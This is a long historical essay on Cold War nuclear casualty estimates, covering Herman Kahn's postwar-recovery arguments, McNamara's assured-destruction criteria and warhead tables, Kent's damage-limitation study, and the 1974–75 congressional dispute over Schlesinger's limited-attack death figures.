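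Kahn's scheme for sharing out contaminated food makes sense because it protects the people at greatest risk, but its success depended on what people were willing to eat. Kahn told an official of the Atomic Energy Commission that B food would cost 5 or 10 cents a quart more than C food. The official replied that C food would sell only if it were at least $50 a quart cheaper than B food. Kahn conceded that the country would not recover quickly if people refused food with a microcurie or so of strontium-90 per kilogram of calcium, roughly the B level.

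Kahn said that before the nuclear tests of the 1950s, a cautious analyst would have predicted a strontium problem 100 times worse than scientists later measured, and would have been discussing the end of American agriculture. "We were just lucky, so to speak," he said. He saw this as a reason to calculate the effects of nuclear war, because nothing in physics guaranteed that a country could survive one. It is also a reason to distrust predictions about effects that nobody has measured.

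#### Genetic damage

Radiation would also cause mutations that parents pass on to their children. Kahn expected the damage to last perhaps a thousand years but to raise birth defects in any one generation by only a fraction of the normal rate. In the book he imagined the share of children born with serious defects rising from about 4 percent to 5. With 4 million births a year, about the number in the United States at the time, another 40,000 children would be born with serious defects every year.

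Kahn's comparison of postwar outcomes depends heavily on when the harm occurs, as his treatment of carbon-14 shows. This radioactive form of carbon would go on causing genetic damage for 10,000 years after a war. Kahn found that horrible, but he argued that the same damage would be much less acceptable if it occurred within 20 years, because no generation could withstand the dose. He was right that spreading out the harm makes national survival more likely, but it does not reduce the total number of people harmed, nearly all of whom would be born long after the decision to fight.

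#### A society that keeps working

RAND examined the main kinds of damage one at a time. Kahn thought that a well-prepared country could handle fallout alone, and that it could rebuild its largest cities if it had evacuated them first. He also thought that if a third of the population died and nothing else happened, the survivors would bury their dead, mourn and carry on. He admitted that the team had "never even looked at" what would happen if all of this occurred together.

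The case for quick recovery is weakest on how the effects of an attack would interact. Rebuilding cities takes food, transport, fuel and healthy workers, and fallout and mass death would make all of them scarce. A badly damaged government would have to organize the work. Kahn believed, "moderately strongly", that these interactions would not be crucial after an attack of the size the subcommittee was studying, but he was certain they would matter after a larger one. The Office of Technology Assessment also thought recovery would depend on whether survivors could organize themselves.

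### Newman's review and Kahn's reply

James Newman, a lawyer and writer on mathematics, reviewed the book for *Scientific American* in March 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and pretended to doubt that Herman Kahn existed, since nobody could write or think that way. Newman objected to Kahn's tone and to the whole idea of planning for nuclear war, so his criticisms didn't depend on whether the book's figures were correct.

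*Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post strongly sympathetic to Kahn, accuses Newman of seizing on the table to claim falsely that Kahn wanted a preventive war or was playing down the effects of nuclear war. Kahn did reject preventive war, but the post is only half right that he did not play down the effects. He described nuclear war as an unprecedented catastrophe, but he also wanted people to believe that it would be less destructive than most of them supposed.

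*Scientific American* declined to print Kahn's reply, and he answered his critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). By then he had left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute, another research organization. He complained that many critics had asked only whether anyone should have written such a book, not whether his views were correct. He compared them to kings who punished messengers of bad news. He asked those who disliked the strategists' "icy rationality" whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". He also argued that assuming the worst leads to defeatism, poor preparations, and pressure for either preventive war or too much accommodation.

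This is a good answer to anyone who thought the subject should be off limits, but it does not address whether the way Kahn spoke had effects of its own. In the 1959 hearings he measured strontium-90 in "sunshine units", then a common term among scientists. Representative Chet Holifield, the subcommittee's chairman, asked him to say "strontium units" instead, because some members were "allergic" to the other name. Kahn joked that he already dealt with enough controversial subjects. The change did not affect his estimates, but Holifield evidently thought that a cheerful name for a cause of bone cancer would influence how people felt about it.

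Kahn complained that the public misunderstood casualty estimates. If a planner said that a measure would reduce deaths from 40 million to 20 million, he wrote, people heard that *only* 20 million would die and concluded that the planner found this tolerable. The complaint was fair, since comparing two disasters does not make either acceptable.

Kahn also wanted to change what people would accept. He urged the government to set its postwar food standards in peacetime and print them in handbooks that looked permanent, so that survivors would not suspect officials of inventing them after the disaster. He also wanted the standards ready in order to "eliminate hysteria in a crisis". He said he would restrict the first stage of the debate to 10,000 people if it were possible.

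Kahn thought attitudes were already changing. At hearings in 1957, witnesses had used "very cataclysmic language" about fractions of a roentgen. Two years later they were discussing much higher doses and adding that, incredible as it seemed, the country could survive. Kahn regarded this as progress towards a sober discussion, though a critic could call it normalization.

A different kind of objection concerned Kahn's facts, and some of the best came from his own testimony. He had not studied the combined effects of an attack, he had no reliable method for estimating recovery, and his food scheme depended on the public's cooperation. These points undermine his claim about normal lives, but they do not show that all nuclear wars would be equally bad. Nicoll's much later review, *courtship doctrine*, touches on both kinds of objection, noting that Kahn's complicated approach is not clearly correct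 and that his prose is often stultifying. Broader moral arguments against calculating with mass death would apply even if his figures were perfect and his language tactful.

Stanley Kubrick read *On Thermonuclear War* while preparing *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), and the film made an altered version of the title of Kahn's table famous. After a rogue American general sends bombers towards the Soviet Union, General Buck Turgidson urges the president to launch a full attack before the Russians can respond. He says the president must choose between two "admittedly regrettable, but nevertheless distinguishable, postwar environments", one with 20 million people dead and the other with 150 million. Turgidson leaves out the option of recalling the bombers to prevent the war, which the president tries to do.

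## McNamara's assured-destruction criteria

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, used estimates of Soviet deaths to decide how many missiles and bombers the United States should buy, whereas Kahn compared wars by how many Americans they would kill. From 1963 McNamara wanted forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a set share of the Soviet Union's people and industry. He called this capability assured destruction. The share of the population changed several times but never fell below a fifth, or about 50 million people.

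### The search for a ceiling

The 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* rejected the extremes of "minimum deterrence", a force good only for retaliation, and "full first strike capability", a force that could disarm the Soviet Union. In June 1962 McNamara announced a policy between the two, in which the United States would aim first at Soviet military forces and avoid cities.

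This kind of counterforce policy had no obvious upper limit, because every new Soviet missile became another target. Strategic Air Command soon asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's main advisers, recalled that McNamara kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

The Air Force wanted the ability to strike first and hold American losses to "levels acceptable in light of the circumstances and the alternatives available", though it did not claim that it could protect the country completely. In February 1962 the Office of the Secretary of Defense had estimated that Soviet retaliation after an American first strike in 1966 would kill between 26 million and 85 million Americans, depending on how much warning the Soviet Union had and what it attacked. McNamara rejected a first-strike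 force in his November 1962 memorandum to Kennedy. He wrote that the Soviet Union could still kill about 50 million Americans, which he did not consider "acceptable".

In their comments on McNamara's draft, which the State Department's Office of the Historian reproduces in an *Editorial Note*, the Joint Chiefs had agreed that a full first-strike capability was not feasible. But they wanted a partial one that would leave the United States with "a relative power advantage" after the war. McNamara was looking at how many Americans would die, while the Joint Chiefs were comparing what each side would have left, as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had done in 1958.

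### Four versions of the criterion

According to Freedman and Michaels (2019) in *Assured Destruction*, McNamara moved abruptly in 1963 from avoiding cities to threatening to destroy them. His staff took a few months to specify how much destruction to threaten, and then revised the figure repeatedly.

| Date | Soviet population to kill | Soviet industry to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 1963 | "a sufficient fraction" | "a sufficient fraction" |
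| 13 November 1963 | 30% (68 million) | 50% |
| 3 December 1964 | 25% (55 million) | more than two-thirds |
| By January 1968 | 20–25% | 50% |

The August 1963 wording survives in a critique of McNamara's draft, *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), in the collection The President and the Bomb. The November figures come from *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, in which Kermit Gordon, the budget director, summarized McNamara's next draft. That draft also required destroying 150 cities and the Soviet government and military controls.

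McNamara gave the 1964 figures in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a top-secret memorandum to Johnson. The last version appears in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith. A second *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian summarizes their account and traces the same figures to McNamara's January 1968 statement to Congress, by which time the criterion was public.

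The two numbers in the 1964 version are slightly inconsistent. The memorandum assumed a Soviet population of 240 million in 1970, and 55 million is 23 percent of that.

### What each extra warhead added

The same memorandum gives the estimated effects of different numbers of one-megaton warheads reaching Soviet cities if the United States aimed them to kill as many people as possible. The columns below for each extra hundred warheads are calculated from those estimates.

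| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (million) | Added deaths per extra 100 (million) | Industry destroyed | Added industry per extra 100 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 21 | 65% | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 11 | 74% | 4.5 |
| 800 | 94 | 6.5 | 77% | 0.8 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 3.8 | 79% | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 2.3 | 80% | 0.3 |

Industrial damage barely increases beyond 400 warheads, while deaths level off much more gradually. Doubling the attack to 800 warheads destroys only another 3 percent of Soviet industry but kills another 26 million people.

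Enthoven and Smith later estimated that 100 delivered warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. This death toll was almost 50 percent higher than in the 1964 memorandum, a bigger change than any in the criterion itself. They estimated that 200 warheads would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. The second hundred therefore added about 15 million deaths, compared with 21 million in the memorandum.

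Both sets of estimates flatten because the largest cities are targeted first. The Department of Defense memorandum put about 24 percent of the Soviet population and 64 percent of Soviet industry in the 100 largest cities. The next hundred cities held another 6 percent of the people and 9 percent of the industry. Americans were far more concentrated, with 57 percent living in the 100 largest US cities.

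Returns also diminish within each city, as the square root damage law predicts. The derivation Schmidt sets out assumes many small weapons of limited reliability. The first weapons are aimed at the crowded centre. Once they have killed enough people there, a weapon aimed a little farther out kills just as many, so the attack spreads outwards and leaves the same density of survivors everywhere inside a circle.

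Let u = r² / 2σ², where σ is again the spread of the population. The people outside the circle make up e^(−u) of the city, and the survivors inside it make up u × e^(−u). Their sum is the law's surviving fraction, with u in place of √X.

To enlarge the circle, the attacker must cover more ground and also hit the centre harder, so u rises only with the square root of the number of weapons.

McNamara's staff made their 1964 estimates before the formula existed, but their results are similar to the formula's. The memorandum estimates that 400 warheads would kill 41 percent of the Soviet urban population. When fitted to that figure, the formula gives 26 percent for 200 warheads and 59 percent for 800, compared with 29 and 56 percent in the memorandum. The gap is wider at 1,600 warheads, where the formula gives 77 percent and the memorandum 70.

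Soviet civil defence could have reduced deaths to slightly below the number the criterion required. The staff estimated that 400 warheads would kill 51 million people instead of 68 million if the Soviet Union had a nationwide programme of fallout shelters. The damage to industry would be the same.

### Where the number came from

People often say that McNamara's staff took the number from the point of diminishing returns. They also say that the staff did not base it on evidence of what would deter Soviet leaders, and this second claim is well supported. In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara wrote that the question of how much destruction was enough "cannot be answered precisely". He thought it reasonable to assume that "any industrialized nation" would find the loss of a quarter of its people and two-thirds of its industry intolerable, but he cited nothing about Soviet leaders in particular.

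Enthoven and Smith were equally open that the criterion was a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the president, Congress and "apparently by the general public as well". Public acceptance may help a policy survive politically, but it is not evidence of what would deter Soviet leaders.

The memorandum also described the damage that would end the Soviet Union as a national society and assumed, without treating deterrence as a separate question, that the threat of this damage would deter an attack. Soviet leaders might have found a much smaller loss intolerable, or they might have discounted a much larger threat if they believed that an American attack was coming anyway.

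Diminishing returns explain the number less well. They help explain the figure for industry, since destroying two-thirds of it would take between 200 and 400 warheads, where the curve bends sharply. The curve for deaths has no such bend. By interpolation, killing 55 million people would take about 280 warheads, and the next hundred would still kill about 11 million more. To judge whether those warheads were worth the money, an analyst would first have to decide how much the extra deaths would add to deterrence, which McNamara's staff had no way to measure.

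By 1968 the size of the force depended on the required number of deaths, and the industrial requirement hardly mattered. According to Enthoven and Smith's figures, 100 warheads would already destroy more than half of Soviet industry but kill only 15 percent of the population.

Some evidence suggests that the size of the force came before its rationale. McNamara's August 1963 draft used assured destruction to justify 1,200 Minuteman missiles without saying how many people they had to kill. A covering note to the critique, in the Office of the Historian's *Comment on DOD Memorandum* (1963), predicted that Enthoven would respond by altering the rationale "without changing the figures". That was an opponent's guess, but Kaufmann, who was on McNamara's side, years later called assured destruction "what I tend to think of as a white lie", a device mainly meant to "fend off the Air Force".

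McNamara may also have had a rough sense of what any country could bear. The 50 million American deaths he refused to accept in 1962 were about a quarter of the population, almost the same share he set for the Soviet Union two years later. No document connects the two figures, but a general limit would fit his phrase about any industrialized nation.

The United States, Britain and France each chose a standard of deterrence that it could afford to meet. Britain and France could deliver far fewer weapons than the United States, and their standards were lower. British planners in the 1970s used the "Moscow criterion", the ability to destroy the Soviet capital and its government. McNamara's staff estimated that the largest Soviet city had 7.3 million people, or 3 percent of the population, so killing everyone in Moscow would have met only about an eighth of the American requirement. French strategists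 argued that a weaker country could deter a stronger one by threatening more damage than its conquest would be worth. If deterring Soviet leaders had required killing a quarter of the population, neither the British nor the French force would have been worth building as an independent deterrent.

### How the criterion limited budgets

In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara turned the criterion into a rule for spending. Once the United States had enough weapons for assured destruction, the services had to justify any additional weapons by showing how many American lives those weapons would save. This was a difficult test for the Air Force, whose larger proposals he had already resisted. As early as October 1961, he had argued that the services' plans would bring strongly diminishing returns, according to the summary in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*.

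McNamara did not apply the criterion as strictly as he could have. His own staff estimated what American forces could do in 1969 after a Soviet first strike, and Gordon attached those estimates to his memorandum.

| Minuteman missiles | Soviet deaths, expected case | Soviet deaths, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 million | 40 million |
| 950 | 158 million | 66 million |
| 1,200 | 164 million | 73 million |
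| 1,400 | 165 million | 75 million |

The requirement at the time was 68 million deaths. In the expected case, bombers, submarines and other missiles would have killed far more than that without any Minuteman missiles. In the pessimistic case, the 950 Minuteman missiles already approved fell only 2 million deaths short. Gordon therefore wanted to slow the programme, which would have cut $571 million from the new spending authority in the 1965 budget.

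McNamara wanted 1,200 missiles because he planned for the pessimistic case. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". The choice of case mattered far more than the choice of criterion. Cutting the required share from 30 to 20 percent would lower the required number of deaths by about 23 million, while estimated deaths in the two cases with no Minuteman missiles differed by 75 million.

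Gordon also listed the objections he expected, including that Congress and the public might not accept a budget that, for the first time, included no further build-up of strategic forces. The United States eventually stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a tenth of what Strategic Air Command had reportedly wanted.

The final force was still much larger than the criterion seemed to require. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara's staff wanted the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, so that any one of them could meet the requirement if the other two failed. If all three worked, the 1964 estimates imply about 109 million Soviet deaths, twice the number McNamara had called sufficient.

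### Kent's study of limiting American deaths

The services could still ask for weapons that would save American lives. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general who worked for Pentagon research director Harold Brown, led a study of how much damage limitation the country could buy. Kent (2008) describes it in *Thinking About America's Defense*.

A contractor used census data to draw circles with a five-mile radius, roughly the lethal radius of a one-megaton bomb, and ranked them by population and manufacturing. The first two were in Manhattan. Kent's team assumed that the Soviet Union would aim each missile where it would destroy the most and would adjust its attack to any American defences. They then divided the money among shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, anti-submarine warfare and attacks on Soviet weapons, until an extra dollar would save the same number of people in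 each.

The Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), an unsigned study for Brown's office, had shown that January how quickly the cost per life saved would rise. It considered 400 Soviet missiles hitting American cities and another 5,000 megatons falling on military targets, and concentrated on blast and fallout. Without civil defence, 30 percent of Americans would survive. Spending $70 million on 70 million fallout shelter spaces would raise this to 38 percent, saving about 17 million people at roughly $4 each. This supports Kahn's case for starting with cheap measures. A full fallout programme costing $5.8 billion would raise survival to 52 percent. The most expensive step considered, raising spending from $16.2 billion to $22.4 billion to add more blast shelters, would save only another 4 million people, at about $1,500 each.

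Kent's final report put the cost of keeping 70 percent of Americans alive at $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for missile defence and $5.2 billion for civil defence. Because the Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles, the team also compared the American cost of saving lives with what the Soviet Union would have to spend to kill more people. The published report estimated that, at this level of survival, the United States would spend 80 cents for every dollar the Soviet Union spent, making defence cheaper than offence.

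Kent says the team later realized that the official rouble-dollar exchange rate had distorted the comparison. When they assumed that missiles cost both countries about the same, the United States had to spend $2 for every dollar the Soviet Union spent to keep 70 percent alive, and probably $6 to keep 90 percent alive. McNamara saw these revised figures. Defence was more expensive at the 90 percent level in both versions, but at 70 percent it was more expensive only after the correction.

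McNamara said that the United States would probably lose such a race and should avoid it. The casualty estimate also made the war-fighting policy harder to adopt, because he expected trouble defending it when critics pointed out that with 70 percent surviving there would be "upwards of 60 million dead". He suggested negotiating a treaty to restrict missile defences instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

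McNamara's December 1964 memorandum describes damage limitation at length as the second of two objectives, although Kent remembered the memorandum as omitting it. McNamara kept the objective but changed how much he would spend on it. He told Johnson that the Soviet Union could keep the United States from assuring the survival of more than 80 percent of its people, and could do so for substantially less than the United States would have to spend.

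The same reasoning counted against Nike-X, the Army's proposed missile defence, which would cost between $8 billion and $24 billion, depending partly on how many cities it covered. The Office of the Historian records that Enthoven's office expected very high deaths on both sides whether the United States defended no cities, 25 cities or about 52. Even so, in 1967 McNamara announced a light system intended mainly against China.

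### The criterion and the war plan

The United States planned to aim most of its weapons at military targets, although McNamara's public statements might have suggested that most were meant for Soviet cities. In its February 1962 tables, the Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 1,607 aim points for mid-1967. Only 200 were urban-industrial, and they would receive 510 of the 4,364 warheads. The other aim points were air bases, missile sites, air defences and other military targets.

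The war planners could choose these targets without McNamara's criterion. When the Air Force sought approval for SIOP-62 in 1960, Kent advised it to present the plan simply as the best use of the available weapons, without claiming that it met a set of objectives. The criterion later helped determine the number of weapons, but the planning staff in Omaha continued to choose their targets.

General Russell Dougherty, a later head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities." This is misleading, since the planners did aim at industry and government offices in cities, but he was right that they did not set out to kill a quarter of the population. The 1962 tables already put deaths above that level, at 26 percent of the population with fallout shelters and 32 percent without them, even though seven out of eight warheads would go to military targets.

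## The 1974–75 dispute over deaths in a limited attack

In March 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told Congress that a Soviet nuclear attack on American military forces might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties. By July 1975 his department was estimating up to about 20 million deaths. The lower estimate was one of Schlesinger's reasons for arguing that a president needed limited nuclear options, preplanned attacks much smaller than the full SIOP.

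### Why Nixon and Kissinger wanted smaller options

President Nixon heard his first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, writes that it startled Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, partly because they could not imagine using any of the options in a crisis. The plan still had the five options of SIOP-63. In 1971 the smallest option would have sent about 3,200 bombs and warheads against 1,700 installations. Kissinger's staff estimated in February 1969 that even after a Soviet first strike, American forces could kill 90 million people, or 40 percent of the Soviet population, compared with the 20 to 25 percent McNamara had required.

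That May, Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon asked many questions about the "kill results" and added, "Obviously worries about the lightly tossed about millions of deaths." The diary is good evidence that the figures disturbed Nixon, but he did little about them at first. When Kissinger asked in July 1970 for a study of what he called the "horror strategy", Nixon showed little enthusiasm.

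Kissinger kept pressing the issue, telling an interagency panel on 9 August 1973 that it would be "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people. The president had other options on paper, but each required thousands of weapons.

Kissinger also had a practical reason for wanting attacks that a president could plausibly threaten and, if necessary, carry out. An adversary might not believe a president whose only threat was catastrophic, and Kissinger told the same meeting that he feared "someone might decide to take a run at us" as Soviet power grew. Kaysen had argued similarly in 1961, when he used the death toll of SIOP-62 to support a smaller first strike.

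In 1972 a panel led by John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, proposed adding selective and limited attacks to the large ones already planned, in the hope of stopping a war early and at a low level of destruction. On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed a directive that took its main ideas from the panel and ordered the Pentagon to prepare a wide range of limited options.

### Schlesinger's case and his first figures

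Schlesinger had revealed the change to reporters a week before Nixon signed the directive, and he set out his reasons in his annual report of 4 March. *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reprints the main passages. He wrote that the Soviet Union could now attack American military targets and spare the cities. An American president would then be reluctant to destroy Soviet cities, because the Soviet Union would destroy American ones in return. Soviet leaders might expect this reluctance and risk a limited attack. Schlesinger wanted the president to have choices "other than suicide or surrender", to make the threat of retaliation believable. He also thought that if deterrence failed anyway, a small response might end the war before either side attacked cities.

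This argument depended partly on how many Americans a limited attack would kill. Schlesinger described an attack that "caused relatively few civilian casualties". If it killed 20 million people, a president might well respond with all available forces, and Soviet leaders would have to plan for that. The threat of massive retaliation would then be more credible than Schlesinger supposed, and smaller options would be less urgent.

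The physicists Drell and von Hippel describe in *Limited Nuclear War* (1976) how the Senate Foreign Relations Committee pursued the point. In his March testimony, Schlesinger contrasted "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties with the "tens and hundreds of millions" that could result from an all-out exchange. Several senators doubted that an attack could be so limited and still achieve anything. Clifford Case of New Jersey asked for the basis of the calculation.

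Schlesinger returned on 11 September and presented results from the Pentagon's computers in secret. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee released a censored record, *Briefing on counterforce attacks* (1975), the following January. In the main case, the Soviet Union exploded a one-megaton warhead over each of the 1,054 silos that held American intercontinental missiles. About 800,000 people would die if Americans had extensive civil defence and used it.

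Sidney Drell later told the senators that the estimate also included another 800,000 people injured or ill from fallout, in testimony reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). Deaths and injuries together therefore came to about 1.6 million, and Schlesinger's phrase "hundreds of thousands" fitted only the deaths. Schlesinger nevertheless concluded that nobody could dismiss the likelihood of limited attacks "on the assumption that massive civilian fatalities and injuries would result".

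### The review by Congress's panel

The committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to check the Pentagon's work. OTA convened a panel that included Drell and was chaired by Jerome Wiesner, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In February 1975 the panel reported that the casualty figures were "substantially too low" for the attacks in question, because the analysts had paid too little attention to intermediate and long-term effects. It also recommended a fuller study, which became OTA's 1979 report.

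The panel also objected to the choice of attack. The Soviet strike in the Pentagon's calculation was "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of American missiles, and the Pentagon had not said how many the strike would destroy. Because a weak enough attack would always kill few people, the panel asked for estimates of the military damage alongside the deaths. It questioned the assumptions about weather, shelter and weapons.

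The Pentagon answered on 11 July 1975. The table below compares its new results with the earlier ones. All the figures come from the Pentagon except the estimates of silos destroyed in the first two rows, which are Drell's.

| Attack on each silo | American deaths | Silos destroyed | Shelter and winds assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton air burst | 0.8 million | well under half | Original shelter, August winds |
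| One 1-megaton surface burst | 3.0 million | well under half | Original shelter, August winds |
| Two 550-kiloton bursts, one in the air and one on the surface | 5.6 million | 42% | Protection cut by 25%, March winds |
| Two 3-megaton bursts, one in the air and one on the surface | 18.3 million | 80% | Protection cut by 25%, March winds |
| Two 1-megaton surface bursts, plus attacks on bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% | Protection cut by 25%, March winds |

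For two 3-megaton surface bursts on each silo, the Pentagon estimated about 20 million deaths.

### Which assumptions changed the total

Most of the silos were in thinly populated country, so fallout would cause most of the deaths. Drell and von Hippel expected the heavier debris from each surface burst to come down within a day or so, over an area stretching hundreds of miles downwind. A one-megaton burst at about 1,000 feet would produce much less of this debris. In the first two rows of the table, which differ only in burst height, the surface bursts kill almost four times as many people.

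According to the Pentagon, air bursts and surface bursts would be about equally good at destroying silos. Its September estimate assumed air bursts, which would kill fewer Americans. A Soviet planner might have chosen surface bursts because they do not have to be placed as precisely.

Larger weapons also raised the total. The third and fourth rows have the same winds, shelter and mixture of bursts, but the yield rises from 550 kilotons to 3 megatons, and the deaths more than triple.

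The attack in the third row explodes only 550 kilotons at the surface of each silo, compared with a full megaton in the second row, yet it kills nearly twice as many people. Drell pointed out that, with the same shelter, the smaller surface explosion should kill fewer. The Pentagon had reduced the assumed protection and changed the month of the attack, so some of the increase between the September and July estimates came from less favourable assumptions about shelter and weather.

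#### Wind

In one of the Pentagon's cases, total casualties were three times higher with typical March winds than with typical June winds. Drell and von Hippel illustrate the reason with Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, where 150 silos each receive two one-megaton surface bursts. They define the lethal zone as the area in which half the people inside ordinary houses would die. If the wind blows east at 20 miles per hour, this zone reaches the Illinois-Indiana border. At 60 miles per hour, which is not unusual at high altitude, it reaches Virginia.

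The zone would cover about 2 percent of the land in the continental United States. The country had six Minuteman bases and three smaller bases for Titan missiles, so fallout would reach many large cities in the Midwest.

#### Shelter

Drell told the senators that the Pentagon had assumed 35 percent of Americans would be in designated shelters with protection factors of 50 to 100, 20 percent in home basements with a factor of about 25, and 45 percent above ground at home with a factor of 3.

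Suppose fallout produces a dose of 1,350 rem outdoors in one town. People above ground at home receive 450 rem, which kills half of them, while people in basements and shelters receive at most 54 rem and survive. If people shelter as the Pentagon assumed, just over a fifth of the town dies. If everyone stays above ground at home, half the town dies. If people shelter as assumed but every protection factor is half as large, those above ground receive 900 rem and almost all of them die, roughly doubling the death toll from the first case. In the Pentagon's national calculation, halving the protection factors raised deaths by more than 50 percent.

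The analysts also assumed that people would stay in shelter for 30 days. Drell and von Hippel thought this highly unlikely given the existing civil defence. A 1962 government guide had called for 25 staff for every 100 people in a shelter, including 10 or 12 trained beforehand, but the government never carried out the plan.

#### Effects after 30 days

The Pentagon's calculation covered only the first 30 days of radiation exposure. Drell estimated that 6 percent of the total radiation, counted from about the moment of the explosion, was still to come. But people far downwind escape the intense radiation of the first hours because the fallout has not yet reached them. Where it lands after 10 hours, residents could still receive about a quarter of their potential dose after 40 days. A dose received slowly is less dangerous because the body repairs some of the damage. When the dose is spread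 over a month, about 600 rem, instead of 450, kills half the people exposed.

The Pentagon also left out deaths from shortages and social breakdown, and the millions of cancers and genetic defects that Drell and von Hippel expected worldwide in the following decades. The July estimates still included only prompt effects and fallout. The Pentagon had responded to the panel's criticism of the assumed attack but had done little about the panel's complaint that the analysts neglected long-term effects.

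### Deaths beside silos destroyed

The attack with two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo would kill 5.6 million people and destroy 42 percent of the silos, leaving about 610 intact. The attack with 3-megaton warheads would kill 18.3 million and destroy 80 percent, leaving about 210. The smaller attack would kill about 13,000 civilians for each silo destroyed, and the larger one would kill about 32,000 more for each additional silo destroyed.

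These results support Drell and von Hippel's main conclusion that a Soviet attack killing relatively few Americans would leave too many missiles intact to be militarily significant, while one that seriously damaged American forces would kill millions. Even after the heaviest attack, the United States could still retaliate with more than 200 land-based missiles, the submarines at sea, and the bombers that had taken off. The attack on bomber and submarine bases would destroy 90 percent of the submarines in port but only 60 percent of the bombers caught on the ground.

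The estimates of military damage also favored the attacker, because the analysts assumed that every Soviet missile would work. In a real attack, the first explosions would probably destroy or deflect some of the warheads that followed, an effect called fratricide. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) notes that in 1983 the Scowcroft commission, appointed by President Reagan, accepted that silos might be vulnerable but judged that this did not really matter as long as other forces could survive.

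But deaths did not track military damage as closely as the silo attacks suggest. The Pentagon also estimated deaths from two other attacks on all the silos and the bomber and submarine bases that would each destroy about 60 percent of the military targets. One would kill 3.2 million people and the other 6.7 million, compared with 16.3 million for the attack in the table. The lowest estimate depended on good use of shelters and fewer surface bursts. It was still four times Schlesinger's September figure, and Americans did not have the shelter system it required.

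The relationship could also change as missiles became more accurate. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead that lands half as far from a silo can destroy it with an eighth of the yield. The Federation of American Scientists' *Solution to Counterforce* (1974) used this rule to explain why small American warheads could soon threaten hardened silos. Smaller warheads would produce less fallout. Schlesinger wanted greater accuracy partly to avoid unintended damage.

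Drell and von Hippel opposed weapons accurate enough to destroy missile silos because, if each side feared losing its missiles in a first strike, it would have reason to fire them early in a crisis. An improvement in accuracy that reduced the deaths in a limited attack could therefore make an attack more likely.

Some useful military targets also lay outside the missile fields. The July estimates included an attack on five American airlift bases during a war in Europe. One 200-kiloton warhead on each would kill about 70,000 people, and one 1.2-megaton warhead on each about 210,000. Closing those bases could seriously delay American reinforcements. Drell and von Hippel's conclusion is therefore strong for attacks on the strategic forces, but it does not cover every limited attack a Soviet commander might have wanted to make.

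### Whether smaller options would save lives

The revised figures left part of Schlesinger's case intact. Even 20 million deaths would be far fewer than the hundred million or more in an all-out war, and by Kahn's 1960 reasoning, a president should want the chance to stop at the lower number. Limited options might also deter Soviet leaders who doubted that an American president would order the full plan.

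However, all the published estimates were for American deaths, and none covered the Soviet civilians an American limited attack would kill, although Kissinger had called killing 80 million people immoral. Drell and von Hippel presumed that an American attack on Soviet silos would create a similar pattern of fallout in the Soviet Union.

A limited attack would also save lives only if the war then stopped, and several officials doubted that it would. According to Burr, General John Meyer, the head of Strategic Air Command, did not think the Soviet Union would see an attack of more than "a few missiles" as limited. Kissinger believed that Soviet leaders would look for excuses not to escalate, but William Colby, the director of central intelligence, warned him that they might escalate through misunderstanding. In August 1974 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was likely to develop some ability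 to fight limited nuclear wars in Europe or against China, but less likely to apply the idea to intercontinental attacks.

Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, took the danger of a limited attack more seriously. At the April 1976 hearing of the Joint Committee on Defense Production, he said he could imagine Soviet leaders attacking military targets and sparing cities if they thought war was unavoidable. According to Leitenberg, Nitze argued more broadly that if the Soviet Union destroyed much of the American missile force with a small part of its own, the United States might not retaliate, because the remaining Soviet weapons could still destroy its cities. Nitze thought this threat to the survivors would restrain a president however many people had already died. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked with von Hippel on an independent analysis for the Senate, was among those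 who answered that no Soviet leader could safely count on such restraint.

William Foster, a former director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the same joint committee that the idea of limited war made the consequences of nuclear war "appear less unacceptable" and so weakened deterrence. He came close to saying that the idea normalized nuclear war. His reasoning is plausible, but he did not identify any official who had become more willing to fight because of the low figures.

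### Policy after the recalculation

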